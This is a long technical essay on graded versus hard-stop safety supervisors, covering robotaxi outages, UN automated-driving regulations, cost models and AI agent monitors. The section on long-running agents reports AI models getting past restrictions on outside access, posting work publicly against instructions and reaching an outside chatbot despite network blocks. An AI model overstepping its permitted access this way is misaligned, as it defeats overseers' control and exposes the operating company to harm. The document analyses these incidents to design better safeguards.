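The largest stoppage of 2026 was in Wuhan, China, where more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted because of what police called a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen showed a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

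No injuries were reported, but the passengers were in danger for as long as the cars stood there. At 80 km/h (22 m/s), a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 86 m to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary robotaxi until the driver is closer than that, the driver will have to swerve to avoid hitting it.

Smaller stoppages have other causes. In March, FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported that Waymo cars had repeatedly got stuck turning right at one junction near Los Angeles, for unclear reasons. A human driver would remember the trouble the next day, but a fleet whose software does not change will repeat the same stop until engineers find the cause or route the cars elsewhere.

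On 4 July, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Clark attributes this to the holiday gridlock (*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, 2026). A stationary robotaxi still has to power its computers and sensors, so a stop that is harmless for ten minutes may leave the car unable to move after several hours. The stop then fails the condition from the first section that a backup must lead to a state in which the vehicle can remain safe.

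Self-driving cars are likely to keep encountering unexpected situations as fleets grow. By August, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and they still encountered situations for which they had no scripted response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Asking, slowing and braking under UN Regulation 157

Regulators have tried to specify how an automated car should come to a stop. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while the person at the wheel does something else. The regulation originally applied at up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). It entered into force in January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

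The regulation combines a gradual handover with an emergency response. The times and the 4 m/s² limit in the table come from the original 2021 text, so an engineer would need to check them against the version now in force.

| Response | When it starts | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Transition demand | The system is about to reach its limits or detects a fault | Asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. The request must become more insistent within 4 s |
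| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The driver has not taken over, normally at least 10 s after the request began | Switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| Emergency manoeuvre | Braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid a collision | Acts at once to avoid the collision or make it less severe |

According to the copy of the regulation on MarkLines, the driver can override the system at any time, and the car must switch off entertainment on its built-in screens as soon as it issues a takeover request.

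The ten-second wait for the driver is useful only if the system can still drive. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 m during the wait and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s², so it has to drive itself for at least 19 seconds and half a kilometre after it first asks for help. This works when the car is approaching the end of a suitable road. After a severe failure, the original text lets the manoeuvre start immediately.

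The limit on braking protects the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so needs 109 m to stop. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 112 m, and the cars come to rest 33 m apart. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m, and the car behind hits it. The gentler stop is safer here if the road ahead is clear, even though it takes twice the distance.

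When the road ahead is not clear, the emergency manoeuvre takes priority. Its purpose is "avoiding or mitigating a collision", according to the definitions quoted in WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features*. Uber's system did not brake hard because a crash was unavoidable, whereas Regulation 157 requires action in the same situation. Under the regulation, Uber's car would not have recognised the pedestrian any earlier, but it would have started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact.

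The original regulation had the car slow down in its own lane, where it might block fast traffic. Allowing it to change lanes helps only if there is a hard shoulder and the car can still sense the vehicles around it. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples of how the right way to stop depends on the fault. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (laser scanner) may have to stop immediately.

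### What the newer UN rules require

A robotaxi cannot ask a driver to take over, so it needs different rules. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted these rules, UN Regulation 185, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

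Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's own safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records this explanation from the forum's March session. Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance after deployment (UN News, 2026).

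The proposed guidance calls the result of a minimal risk manoeuvre a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where it should stop. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, for example in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

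This flexibility is useful because no single stopping place would suit both a motorway lorry and an urban shuttle, but it also makes a bad stop harder to identify. In an April 2026 paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE noted that the draft neither defined an unsafe location nor required a report when a vehicle reached the condition in one. Under such a rule, a robotaxi that stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with its parking brake on might still count as having reached the condition. The forum amended the fallback requirements before the June vote, so SAE's comment may not apply to the version put to the vote.

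Other parts of the rules may cover some of these cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes a separate SAE proposal that every vehicle should aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The draft also restricts unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal in the same document clarifies that slowing for a traffic light or waiting to turn doesn't count as unreasonable, even if other drivers have to adjust. Blocking a junction for 15 minutes during a power cut would be much harder to defend, but the proposal gives no time limit.

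### Telling a safe stop from an unsafe one

Speed and distance are enough for ETCS because the railway keeps other trains off the track ahead and behind. A supervisor for a road vehicle needs more information because other vehicles may be close by.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether braking can still reduce the harm, even if it cannot prevent a crash | Uber's system held back its brakes when it could not avoid the collision |
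| Where every recently detected person is, including under the car | Cruise's car moved off after losing track of the woman |
| Whether drivers behind have enough time and distance to stop | A car in a fast lane may be hit after it stops, or while it brakes |
| What the car would block | Waymo's cars were a bigger problem in a junction than they would have been at the kerb |
| Which sensors, brakes and steering parts still work | A car that cannot sense the next lane cannot safely cross it to reach the shoulder |
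| How long help will take, and how long the battery will last | A short wait can become a long one when many cars need help |
| Whether other cars are stopping for the same reason | A shared fault can overwhelm staff and block every route at once |

For a car that has already stopped, these facts feed into one comparison. Staying adds risk every minute, while moving carries its risk once. If the chance of being hit while stationary is *λ* per minute, help is *T* minutes away, and moving has a chance *p* of an equally serious accident, then moving is safer when

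*p* < *λT*

for small probabilities. Suppose that *λ* is one in 10,000. If help is 20 minutes away, the car should move if the risk of doing so is below 0.2%. If help is three minutes away, the limit falls to 0.03%. A backlog of requests therefore strengthens the case for moving to the kerb, and a missing pedestrian strengthens the case for staying.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for each street, and a car with a faulty sensor may not be able to estimate them at all. Engineers can instead choose a default for each type of road in advance. For example, a car with a minor fault on a motorway might continue slowly to the next exit, while a car that has hit someone stays where it is until a person has checked underneath it. The supervisor then needs to recognise only the type of road and the type of fault, although Cruise's misread side impact shows that a supervisor can get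 even these wrong.

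## What changes when the controller is a software agent?

A software agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files, query databases or send messages. The model proposes each action and ordinary code carries it out, so a supervisor in that code can check every proposal first. The supervisor can wait until the agent proposes the dangerous action itself, because a blocked command doesn't run. It needs no margin for speed or braking distance, unlike a train's supervisor, which must act before the train passes its last braking point to prevent an overrun.

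Blocking an action does not undo earlier ones, and a single action can take a software agent out of the recoverable set. A deleted file can be restored while a backup exists, but an email can't be recalled once a customer has read it. Because the agent may not approach the boundary of the recoverable set gradually, its supervisor has to grade responses mainly by the type of action. Reading a file might need no check, while sending one outside the company might need a person's approval.

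### A database migration stopped midway

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move a million customer records into a new table with a different address format. The agent copies 10,000 records at a time and, after each batch, emails those customers to ask them to check their converted addresses. The website keeps using the old table until the copy is complete. After 40 batches, the disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes deleting the 400,000 copied records from the old table.

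| Response | What happens next | What remains to be dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The agent frees disk space and continues copying | 400,000 customers cannot log in until the website uses the new table |
| Ask for approval | The agent waits for an engineer | Copied records go out of date as customers change their details |
| Restrict tools | The agent loses the right to delete but continues copying | The disk may fill up before the copy is complete |
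| Roll back | The supervisor deletes the new table, and the old one is still complete | 400,000 customers have an email about a change that the shop has reversed |
| Terminate | The agent's process ends | There is a partial copy on a nearly full disk, and nobody is working on it |

Copied records go out of date during the wait for approval. If 100 customers an hour change their details, about 40 of them already have a copied record, so an engineer who answers ten hours later will find about 400 records that need copying again. That is still far better than locking out 400,000 customers, so the best response is probably to block the deletion and ask the engineer for more disk space.

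Terminating the agent is safer if the database treats each batch as a transaction, so that the batch is copied completely or not at all. But the transaction does not cover the emails. If the agent stops after copying a batch but before sending its emails, 10,000 customers get no email, and a restarted agent without a reliable record of what was sent might email another 10,000 twice.

The rollback is harmless only because the deletion has not happened yet. After the deletion, the new table would hold the only up-to-date copy of 400,000 records, and the rollback would delete it. Restoring the records from a backup made four hours earlier would lose about 160 changes. A supervisor therefore has to check the current state before it runs a rollback, even one that was safe a minute ago.

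### Enforcement systems in tests

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user. It has four possible responses:

- stop the task
- ask the user to inspect the action
- carry out a predefined action
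- tell the language model which rule it broke and let it plan something else

The last response relies on the judgement of the model that proposed the unsafe action, so it is the weakest safeguard unless the rules also check the new plan.

In one test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It refused many of them but tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. Most of the misses were side-channel weaknesses, where a program leaks secrets through effects such as its running time. A rule that searches code for particular commands is poorly suited to finding these.

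Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs themselves, judged 58 harmless and let them run. About one flag in six was therefore a nuisance intervention, even though every instruction in the test was meant to be risky. A developer doing ordinary work would probably see a higher share.

Another test used a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the rules prevented about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished. One rule stops the robot from pouring water onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet. This protects a laptop, but it would also end a harmless task if someone had left a bucket off the list, and it leaves the robot holding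 a full mug whenever it intervenes.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how well the rules would catch hazards that nobody foresaw. Rules that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote from examples caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the robot's hazardous actions.

AgentSpec has no built-in rollback, although an engineer could write an undo script as a predefined action. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a design that includes rollback and monitors actions while they run. In 1,000 simulated robot trials, the design blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. Two simpler designs that only check actions beforehand did equally well on this measure, but they let every violation that arose during an action continue. With monitoring, only 22.2% of these violations continued. The robot recovered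 from 90.7% of failures, but rollback succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions had no reversible effect.

These figures depend heavily on the simulation's setup. The simulation gave the monitor a fixed chance of noticing each violation, averaging 60%, so the 61.3% detection rate does not show how well a monitor would detect real violations. It also drew human approvals at random, so it tested whether the system waits for an approval but not whether people approve the right things. Removing the recovery component gave a more informative result. Recovery fell from 93.0% to 31.1% while detection hardly changed, so a system that detects violations well may still recover from them poorly.

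*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) mainly proposes a design, in which a supervisor can allow, block, revise or escalate an action. The supervisor uses a safety score, the uncertainty of that score, and a measure of how few similar cases people have already audited. If the uncertainty or the audit measure is too high, the action does not run and the case goes to a reviewer. If the safety check takes too long, the supervisor also refuses irreversible actions, but it may let less risky ones proceed and record them for later review.

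Malomgré and Simoens tested part of their design on 15 fixed messages for a simulated hospital assistant. At first the supervisor allowed six replies and escalated nine. After two updates it allowed nine, blocked six and escalated none. The test repeated the same cases that the updates had addressed, so it shows that the update process works but not that the supervisor would handle new messages correctly. The design also includes explicit confirmation, a restricted set of tools and a degraded mode for when the safety check keeps failing, but the test counted only allowed, blocked and escalated replies. They do not claim that the system is ready for clinical use.

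### Approval requests in everyday use

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. On several plans, a classifier model now judges each action automatically by default, replacing most of these requests.

Hyrax, a vendor's blog, reports that in Anthropic's comparison of the two methods, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 937 (89%). Habituation, as with the AWS horn, explains only part of the gap, because testers caught only about 17% early in a session, before the rate fell to about 5%. Catch rates also don't count false alarms, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier can block harmless actions as well as miss risky ones.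 The figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the product it tested.

If the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks, the system eventually asks the user. Like Zhong and colleagues' fallback ladder for robots, this involves the user only when the automatic response has not resolved the problem.

A sandbox restricts tools in advance by isolating them from everything they could damage. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

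Some users combine these methods. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes the self-driving company Nuro, whose engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and leave the rest to the classifier. One engineer switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews colleagues' code, and checks each review before it goes out. In the migration example, the same policy would ban the deletion, leave the copying to the classifier and require approval for the emails.

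### Switching to a weaker model

Developers also use a fallback that resembles Simplex, in which a less capable model answers requests that a classifier flags as risky. The danger here is usually that a user will misuse the agent's abilities, not that the agent will make a mistake. Engineers trust a Simplex backup because they have verified it, whereas a weaker model is safer only because it is less able to help an attacker.

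OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an early version for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Automatic monitors sent suspicious cybersecurity work to the older GPT-5.2. Users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity, so the restriction acted as a latch on the account. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI delays certain requests for additional safety checks, and the user can either wait or retry with a faster but less capable model.

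Anthropic varies the response by model and type of request, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains.

| Flagged request | Response of Opus 5 | Response of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Switches to Opus 4.8 | Switches to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology that could also serve harmful ends | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 |
| Certain work on building advanced language models | No switch | Switches to Opus 5 |
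| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocks the request | Blocks the request |

After a switch, the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back. The system may then switch again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. The weaker model has its own safety checks, so it may also refuse the request. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case an alarm pauses the conversation. The same alarm can therefore lead to a partial limit or a halt, depending on this setting.

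The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. This matters for long tasks. If the migration agent opened a security report and triggered a switch after batch 40, a weaker model would have to finish or repair the job. The weaker model would be less useful to an attacker, but it might also be more likely to delete the wrong table.

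The partial limit removes most of the model's value for some professions. Anthropic tells cybersecurity users of its Fable 5 models to expect frequent switches and advises against using those models for professional biology research.

Users also need to know when a limit is in force. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at certain AI development work without telling users. After strong criticism, it apologised and replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. A hidden limit is risky even when the classifier is right, because users may rely on work without knowing that the system has made it worse.

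### Pausing a long-running agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Its instructions for one task were to post results only on the company's internal Slack. The model also found a public project's instructions to submit results there, got past the restrictions on outside access and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but this did not reverse its effect, because other participants had already read it and six later record-setting entries cited it.

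After this and similar incidents, OpenAI decided to pause internal access to the model; the pause was not automatic. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor. It then restored limited access.

The new monitor intervenes automatically, within a single session. It examines the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. For example, an agent that reads a customer table, writes a summary and emails the file might pass three separate checks while sending private data outside the company. If the monitor detects signs that the model is crossing a boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The pause latches, so the session resumes only if the user judges that the alarm was false and lets the model continue.

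OpenAI tested the safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported that they caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and judged all the misses to be low severity, but it gave no numbers. The model's behavior also varies between reruns. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. The command did no harm because it timed out, so its low severity rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, and said it was still tuning the monitor to interrupt less often.

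A later incident shows how much time a human decision can add. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite network restrictions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. An automatic pause at the first alert would have removed most of that delay, and because the agent was in training, a false alarm would have wasted only computing time. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent this kind of access without waiting for an alert. It also suspended training of its most advanced models, again by company decision.

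## When does a graded response beat a single hard stop?

A supervisor that can only stop the system is simpler to build and check than one with several steps. The extra steps are justified only if they reduce the combined harm from accidents and interruptions. A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates when they can, and several experiments show effects it omits.

### A cost comparison

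Suppose a monitor raises an alarm. If the supervisor does nothing, harm follows with probability *p* and causes a loss of *L*. A stop prevents the harm but causes a loss of *C* in work. A partial limit, such as a lower speed, causes a loss of *c* and leaves a fraction *r* of the risk.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue | *pL* |
| Partial limit | *c* + *rpL* |
| Stop | *C* |

The limit is cheaper than continuing when *p* > *c* / ((1 − *r*)*L*), and cheaper than stopping when *p* < (*C* − *c*) / (*rL*). Some value of *p* meets both conditions only if

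*c* / ((1 − *r*)*L*) < (*C* − *c*) / (*rL*)

Multiplying both sides by *r*(1 − *r*)*L* gives *rc* < (1 − *r*)(*C* − *c*), which simplifies to

*c* < *C*(1 − *r*)

The size of the harm affects where the thresholds lie, but not whether the limit is ever worth using. A limit that removes 80% of the risk has to cause less than 80% of the disruption that a stop causes, and one that removes 5% has to cause less than 5%.

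With *L* = 1,000, *C* = 10, *c* = 1 and *r* = 0.2, the limit is the best response for *p* between 0.00125 and 0.045. If *r* is 0.95, the limit is never the best response, because *c* would have to be below 0.5. The supervisor should then stop the system whenever *p* is above a single threshold, *C*/*L* = 0.01. The same rule applied to the robot arm in the section on choosing a response, where slowing down was never the best choice once slow contact was almost as harmful as fast contact.

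The limit reduces expected loss most at *p* = 0.01, where continuing and stopping each have an expected loss of 10 and the limit has 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. The reduction falls to zero at either end of the range. An extra step is therefore worth adding only if many alarms fall well inside the range. If almost every alarm is either trivial (*p* = 0.0001) or serious (*p* = 0.3), the limit would bring little benefit for the work of building and testing it.

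The model leaves out the time that a limit can buy. At *p* = 0.05, a stop costs 10 and a lasting limit costs 11, so the model chooses the stop. But suppose the limit lasts only a few seconds, after which the monitor knows whether the danger is real. If it is, the supervisor stops the system. Suppose also that in 2% of the real cases the harm happens before the monitor knows. The expected cost is then

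1 + 0.05 × (0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 10) ≈ 2.5

which is a quarter of the cost of stopping at once. Waiting remains cheaper as long as the harm comes early in fewer than about 17% of the real cases.

The model also assumes that stopping is harmless, which the robotaxi incidents contradict. If a stop in a traffic lane has a 2% chance of causing an equally serious crash, its expected loss rises from 10 to 30. The better limit then has the lowest expected loss up to *p* = 0.145 instead of 0.045. Even the weak limit with *r* = 0.95 becomes useful, but only for *p* between about 0.02 and 0.031.

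A graded response can do better than a single hard stop when the monitor greatly underestimates *p*, and worse when the underestimate is moderate. Suppose the true probability is 0.1, so the best choice is to stop, with a loss of 10. If the monitor estimates 0.005, a supervisor whose only intervention is a hard stop will let the controller continue, with an expected loss of 100, while one that also has the better limit will apply it, with an expected loss of 21. If the monitor estimates 0.03, the first supervisor will stop, with a loss of 10, while the second will again apply the limit, with an expected loss of 21.

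### What a controller learns from its supervisor

The calculation treats the controller as fixed, but a network that trains under a supervisor adapts to the interventions. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared safety filters with supervisors that switch to a backup. They trained 880 reinforcement learning agents in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft.

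In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The supervisor enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. After training, the researchers ran each agent 100 times with the supervisor on and 100 times with it off. They counted an agent as dependent on the supervisor if it did much worse without it.

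Switching produced the agents that were most consistent and least dependent on the monitor, but only when engineers had defined the safe region with formulas in advance. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to exploration. A switch doesn't intervene until the last moment, so the agent tries a wider range of commands and experiences their results. A filter starts correcting earlier and steers the agent away from the boundary, so the training data contain more near-duplicates. Agents trained with a filter docked successfully sooner but needed more training to reach a high score.

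Agents still came to depend on a switching supervisor when it found the safe region by simulating the backup during the run. The next table covers agents trained under switching supervisors with PPO, one of the study's two learning algorithms. Some also lost points during training whenever the supervisor intervened.

| Task | Safe region | Penalty for interventions | Docked, supervisor on | Docked, supervisor off |
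|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Simulated | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Simulated | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 2D docking | Defined in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Defined in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| 3D docking | Simulated | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Simulated | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The docking rate understates how much the agents trained without a penalty depend on the supervisor. In 2D docking with a region defined in advance, these agents docked almost as often with the supervisor off as with it on. But with it off, they broke the safety limits on an average of 155 steps in runs of about 230. The penalised agents did so about once in 700 steps. With the supervisor on, the penalty cut interventions from 242 per run to about one.

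The penalty works because it marks the agent's replaced proposals as mistakes, which nothing else in the training data does. When the supervisor replaces a command, the data pair the agent's proposal with the result of the replacement. If the agent proposes to speed up and the supervisor slows it down instead, the proposal appears to have led to a safe slowdown.

When Hamilton and colleagues recorded the replacement command instead in the same docking task, none of the PPO agents docked, with or without the supervisor. When active, the supervisor intervened at practically every step. Agents trained this way on the pendulum kept it upright for all 200 steps with the supervisor but for only 65 on average without it. Zhao's second train network did learn from corrected commands, but only from the best complete runs.

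These results favour a penalty more clearly than they favour switching. In the 2D task, agents trained without a supervisor but penalised for breaking the limits also broke them only about once per run, though they docked less often (68%). Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more than a supervisor during training. They compared the four types of supervisor using only penalised PPO agents, and they note that whether a particular agent becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance.

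*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) found that a hard override can also make a controller more capable. Its simulated agents learned to choose both a command and how long to hold it before sending the next one. Long holds save computing and communication, but an unstable machine can tip over during one. A supervisor predicts the machine's tilt at the end of the hold. If the tilt would exceed a threshold, the supervisor replaces the command with a backup controller's, holds it for the shortest time allowed, and penalizes the agent 100 points.

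| Machine | Average hold, trained with the override | Average hold, trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The agents without the override also let the cart and the drone drift much further from their targets. Haroon and colleagues removed the override and its penalty together, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

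Another comparison comes closer to isolating the override's effect by keeping the same test for danger but replacing the override with a penalty that grew while violations continued. The resulting agents' holds were 21% to 52% shorter, and the violation rate on the drone reached 35%. According to Haroon and colleagues, an agent can commit to long holds when the override handles safety but has to be more cautious when it faces only a penalty.

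This advantage did not appear in a harder task, which used a drone that could move in three dimensions and a different learning algorithm. There, agents with only a penalty held their commands for about 0.31 s with no violations, compared with 0.30 s for agents with the override.

### Returning control after retraining

After an unsafe command, early versions of Simplex disabled the main controller until a person re-enabled it. This prevents the controller from repeating its error, but it also ends the task or leaves it to a less capable backup. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) proposes retraining the neural controller while the backup is in control, then switching back to it automatically.

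After the supervisor switches to the backup, the network keeps proposing commands, but they are not executed. The supervisor simulates each command for one step, penalises it if it would have taken the system out of the recoverable set, and adds the result to the training data. The network therefore learns from its unsafe proposals without causing harm.

Phan and colleagues tested this choice of training data on a simulated pendulum. In one method, the backup's command replaced each unsafe proposal, the network trained on the replacement, and the run continued. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own proposal, and the backup only ended the run safely. With both learning algorithms they tried, networks trained by the first method produced an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, typically within about 15 steps. Networks trained with the penalty produced none in 500 steps.

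This result agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' failure to train agents on replacement commands. Of the methods in these experiments, ending the run after an unsafe proposal is also the closest to training with a hard stop. But the two methods differ in the penalty and the recorded command as well as in whether the run ends, so the result does not show that stopping helps. Hamilton and colleagues' penalised agents learned to avoid interventions even though their runs continued.

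Before returning control to the network, the supervisor can simulate it for several steps to check that it would not need the backup again. A simpler rule is to wait until the system is well clear of the boundary. Phan and colleagues used this rule for a rover that drives among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s². The rover needs 0.2 m to brake from full speed and must keep 0.2 m clear of obstacles, and another 0.01 m allows for the gaps between its sensors. The backup therefore takes over 0.41 m from an obstacle if the rover is at full speed. It stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives it until every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

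The extra 0.40 m is the distance the rover covers in half a second at full speed, so the network cannot trigger another switch immediately. Choosing this distance poorly causes frequent switching but does not make the rover unsafe, because the monitor can still switch to the backup after the network regains control.

The backup had to take over in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. Under the early Simplex rule, a person would have had to re-enable the network in each of those runs. The backup was in charge for about 71,000 steps, and each step provided one retraining update. Phan and colleagues then ran the network without a supervisor from 1,000 starting positions.

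| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 updates | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Retraining eventually improved every outcome, but at first more runs timed out. After 50,000 updates, the rover was safer but more likely to get stuck. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures show how well the network learned one course.

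In a second test, the network controlled a simulated insulin pump for patients with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin from a patient, so the backup turns the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600.

Both tests used the same equations to retrain the network and then to evaluate it. With a real patient, the simulation used to determine whether a proposal was unsafe could be wrong, and retraining would then teach the network the simulation's error. Phan and colleagues also assume that the network and the backup both have access to the full state of the system.

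### Blending against takeover

Briefly taking all authority from a controller can also work better than sharing it. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. A person watched the robot and corrected it with a gamepad. With takeover, the robot followed only the person while the person was steering. With blending, it averaged the person's and the model's commands equally. A third rule gave the model more weight when its direction agreed with the person's. In all cases, the model regained full control as soon as the person released the stick.

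Fourteen people used the system in simulation and 13 on a real arm. They also did the tasks by remote control alone.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time per success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 44.8 s |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 42.4 s |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 34.4 s |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 37.8 s |
| Weight by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 36.1 s |

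Takeover succeeded more often than equal blending in both settings. Zhou and colleagues tested each method for statistical significance against the person alone and the model alone, but they didn't test takeover against blending, so that difference could be partly due to chance.

The difference is plausibly real, at least in simulation, because one simulated task required the person to keep moving the arm in the opposite direction to the model. Equal blending can then leave the arm stuck, like the drone at the fence in the section on continuous limits. In simulation, people also rated blending as slightly more work than doing everything themselves (53 points out of 100 compared with 49), while they rated takeover at 32.

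The agreement rule avoids this problem by acting almost like takeover when it matters. If *θ* is the angle between the two commands, the model's weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos *θ*))

The model's weight is 99.8% when the commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they point in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues warn that when the commands only partly conflict, following the mixture may still cause a collision, as in the earlier example of the car and the tree.

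These results apply only partly to automatic supervisors. The person recognised when the robot was going wrong and also knew how to complete the task. A typical backup can keep the robot safe but can't put a cup on a plate, so having it take over would prevent harm without improving the success rate as much. Still, the results suggest that when a controller is confidently wrong, removing all its authority for a few seconds can be better than leaving it with half.

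### A switch that never fired

A mild limit can do harm while the severe response behind it goes unused. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in a driving simulator. They mainly studied whether a vision-language-action model drives better with more detailed written instructions, such as "turn left, but yield to the pedestrian", but they also added a supervisor based on Simplex.

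The supervisor hands the car to a rule-based planner if the route requires a turn but the model's planned path heads less than 20° in that direction as the car approaches the junction. It does the same if the model applies the throttle but the car stays almost stationary for 1.5 seconds. It also limits steering to 80% and throttle to 90% of their maximum at all times.

Li and colleagues logged 96 supervised route runs, and the switch never fired, so only the permanent limits could have affected the driving. The scores below are for a version of the model retrained on ranked driving examples. They combine the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, with a maximum of 100.

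| Supervisor | Ordinary instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 40.5 |
| Unused switch and permanent limits | 33.2 | 35.7 |
| Emergency braking when a collision is less than 2 s away | 22.0 | Not reported |

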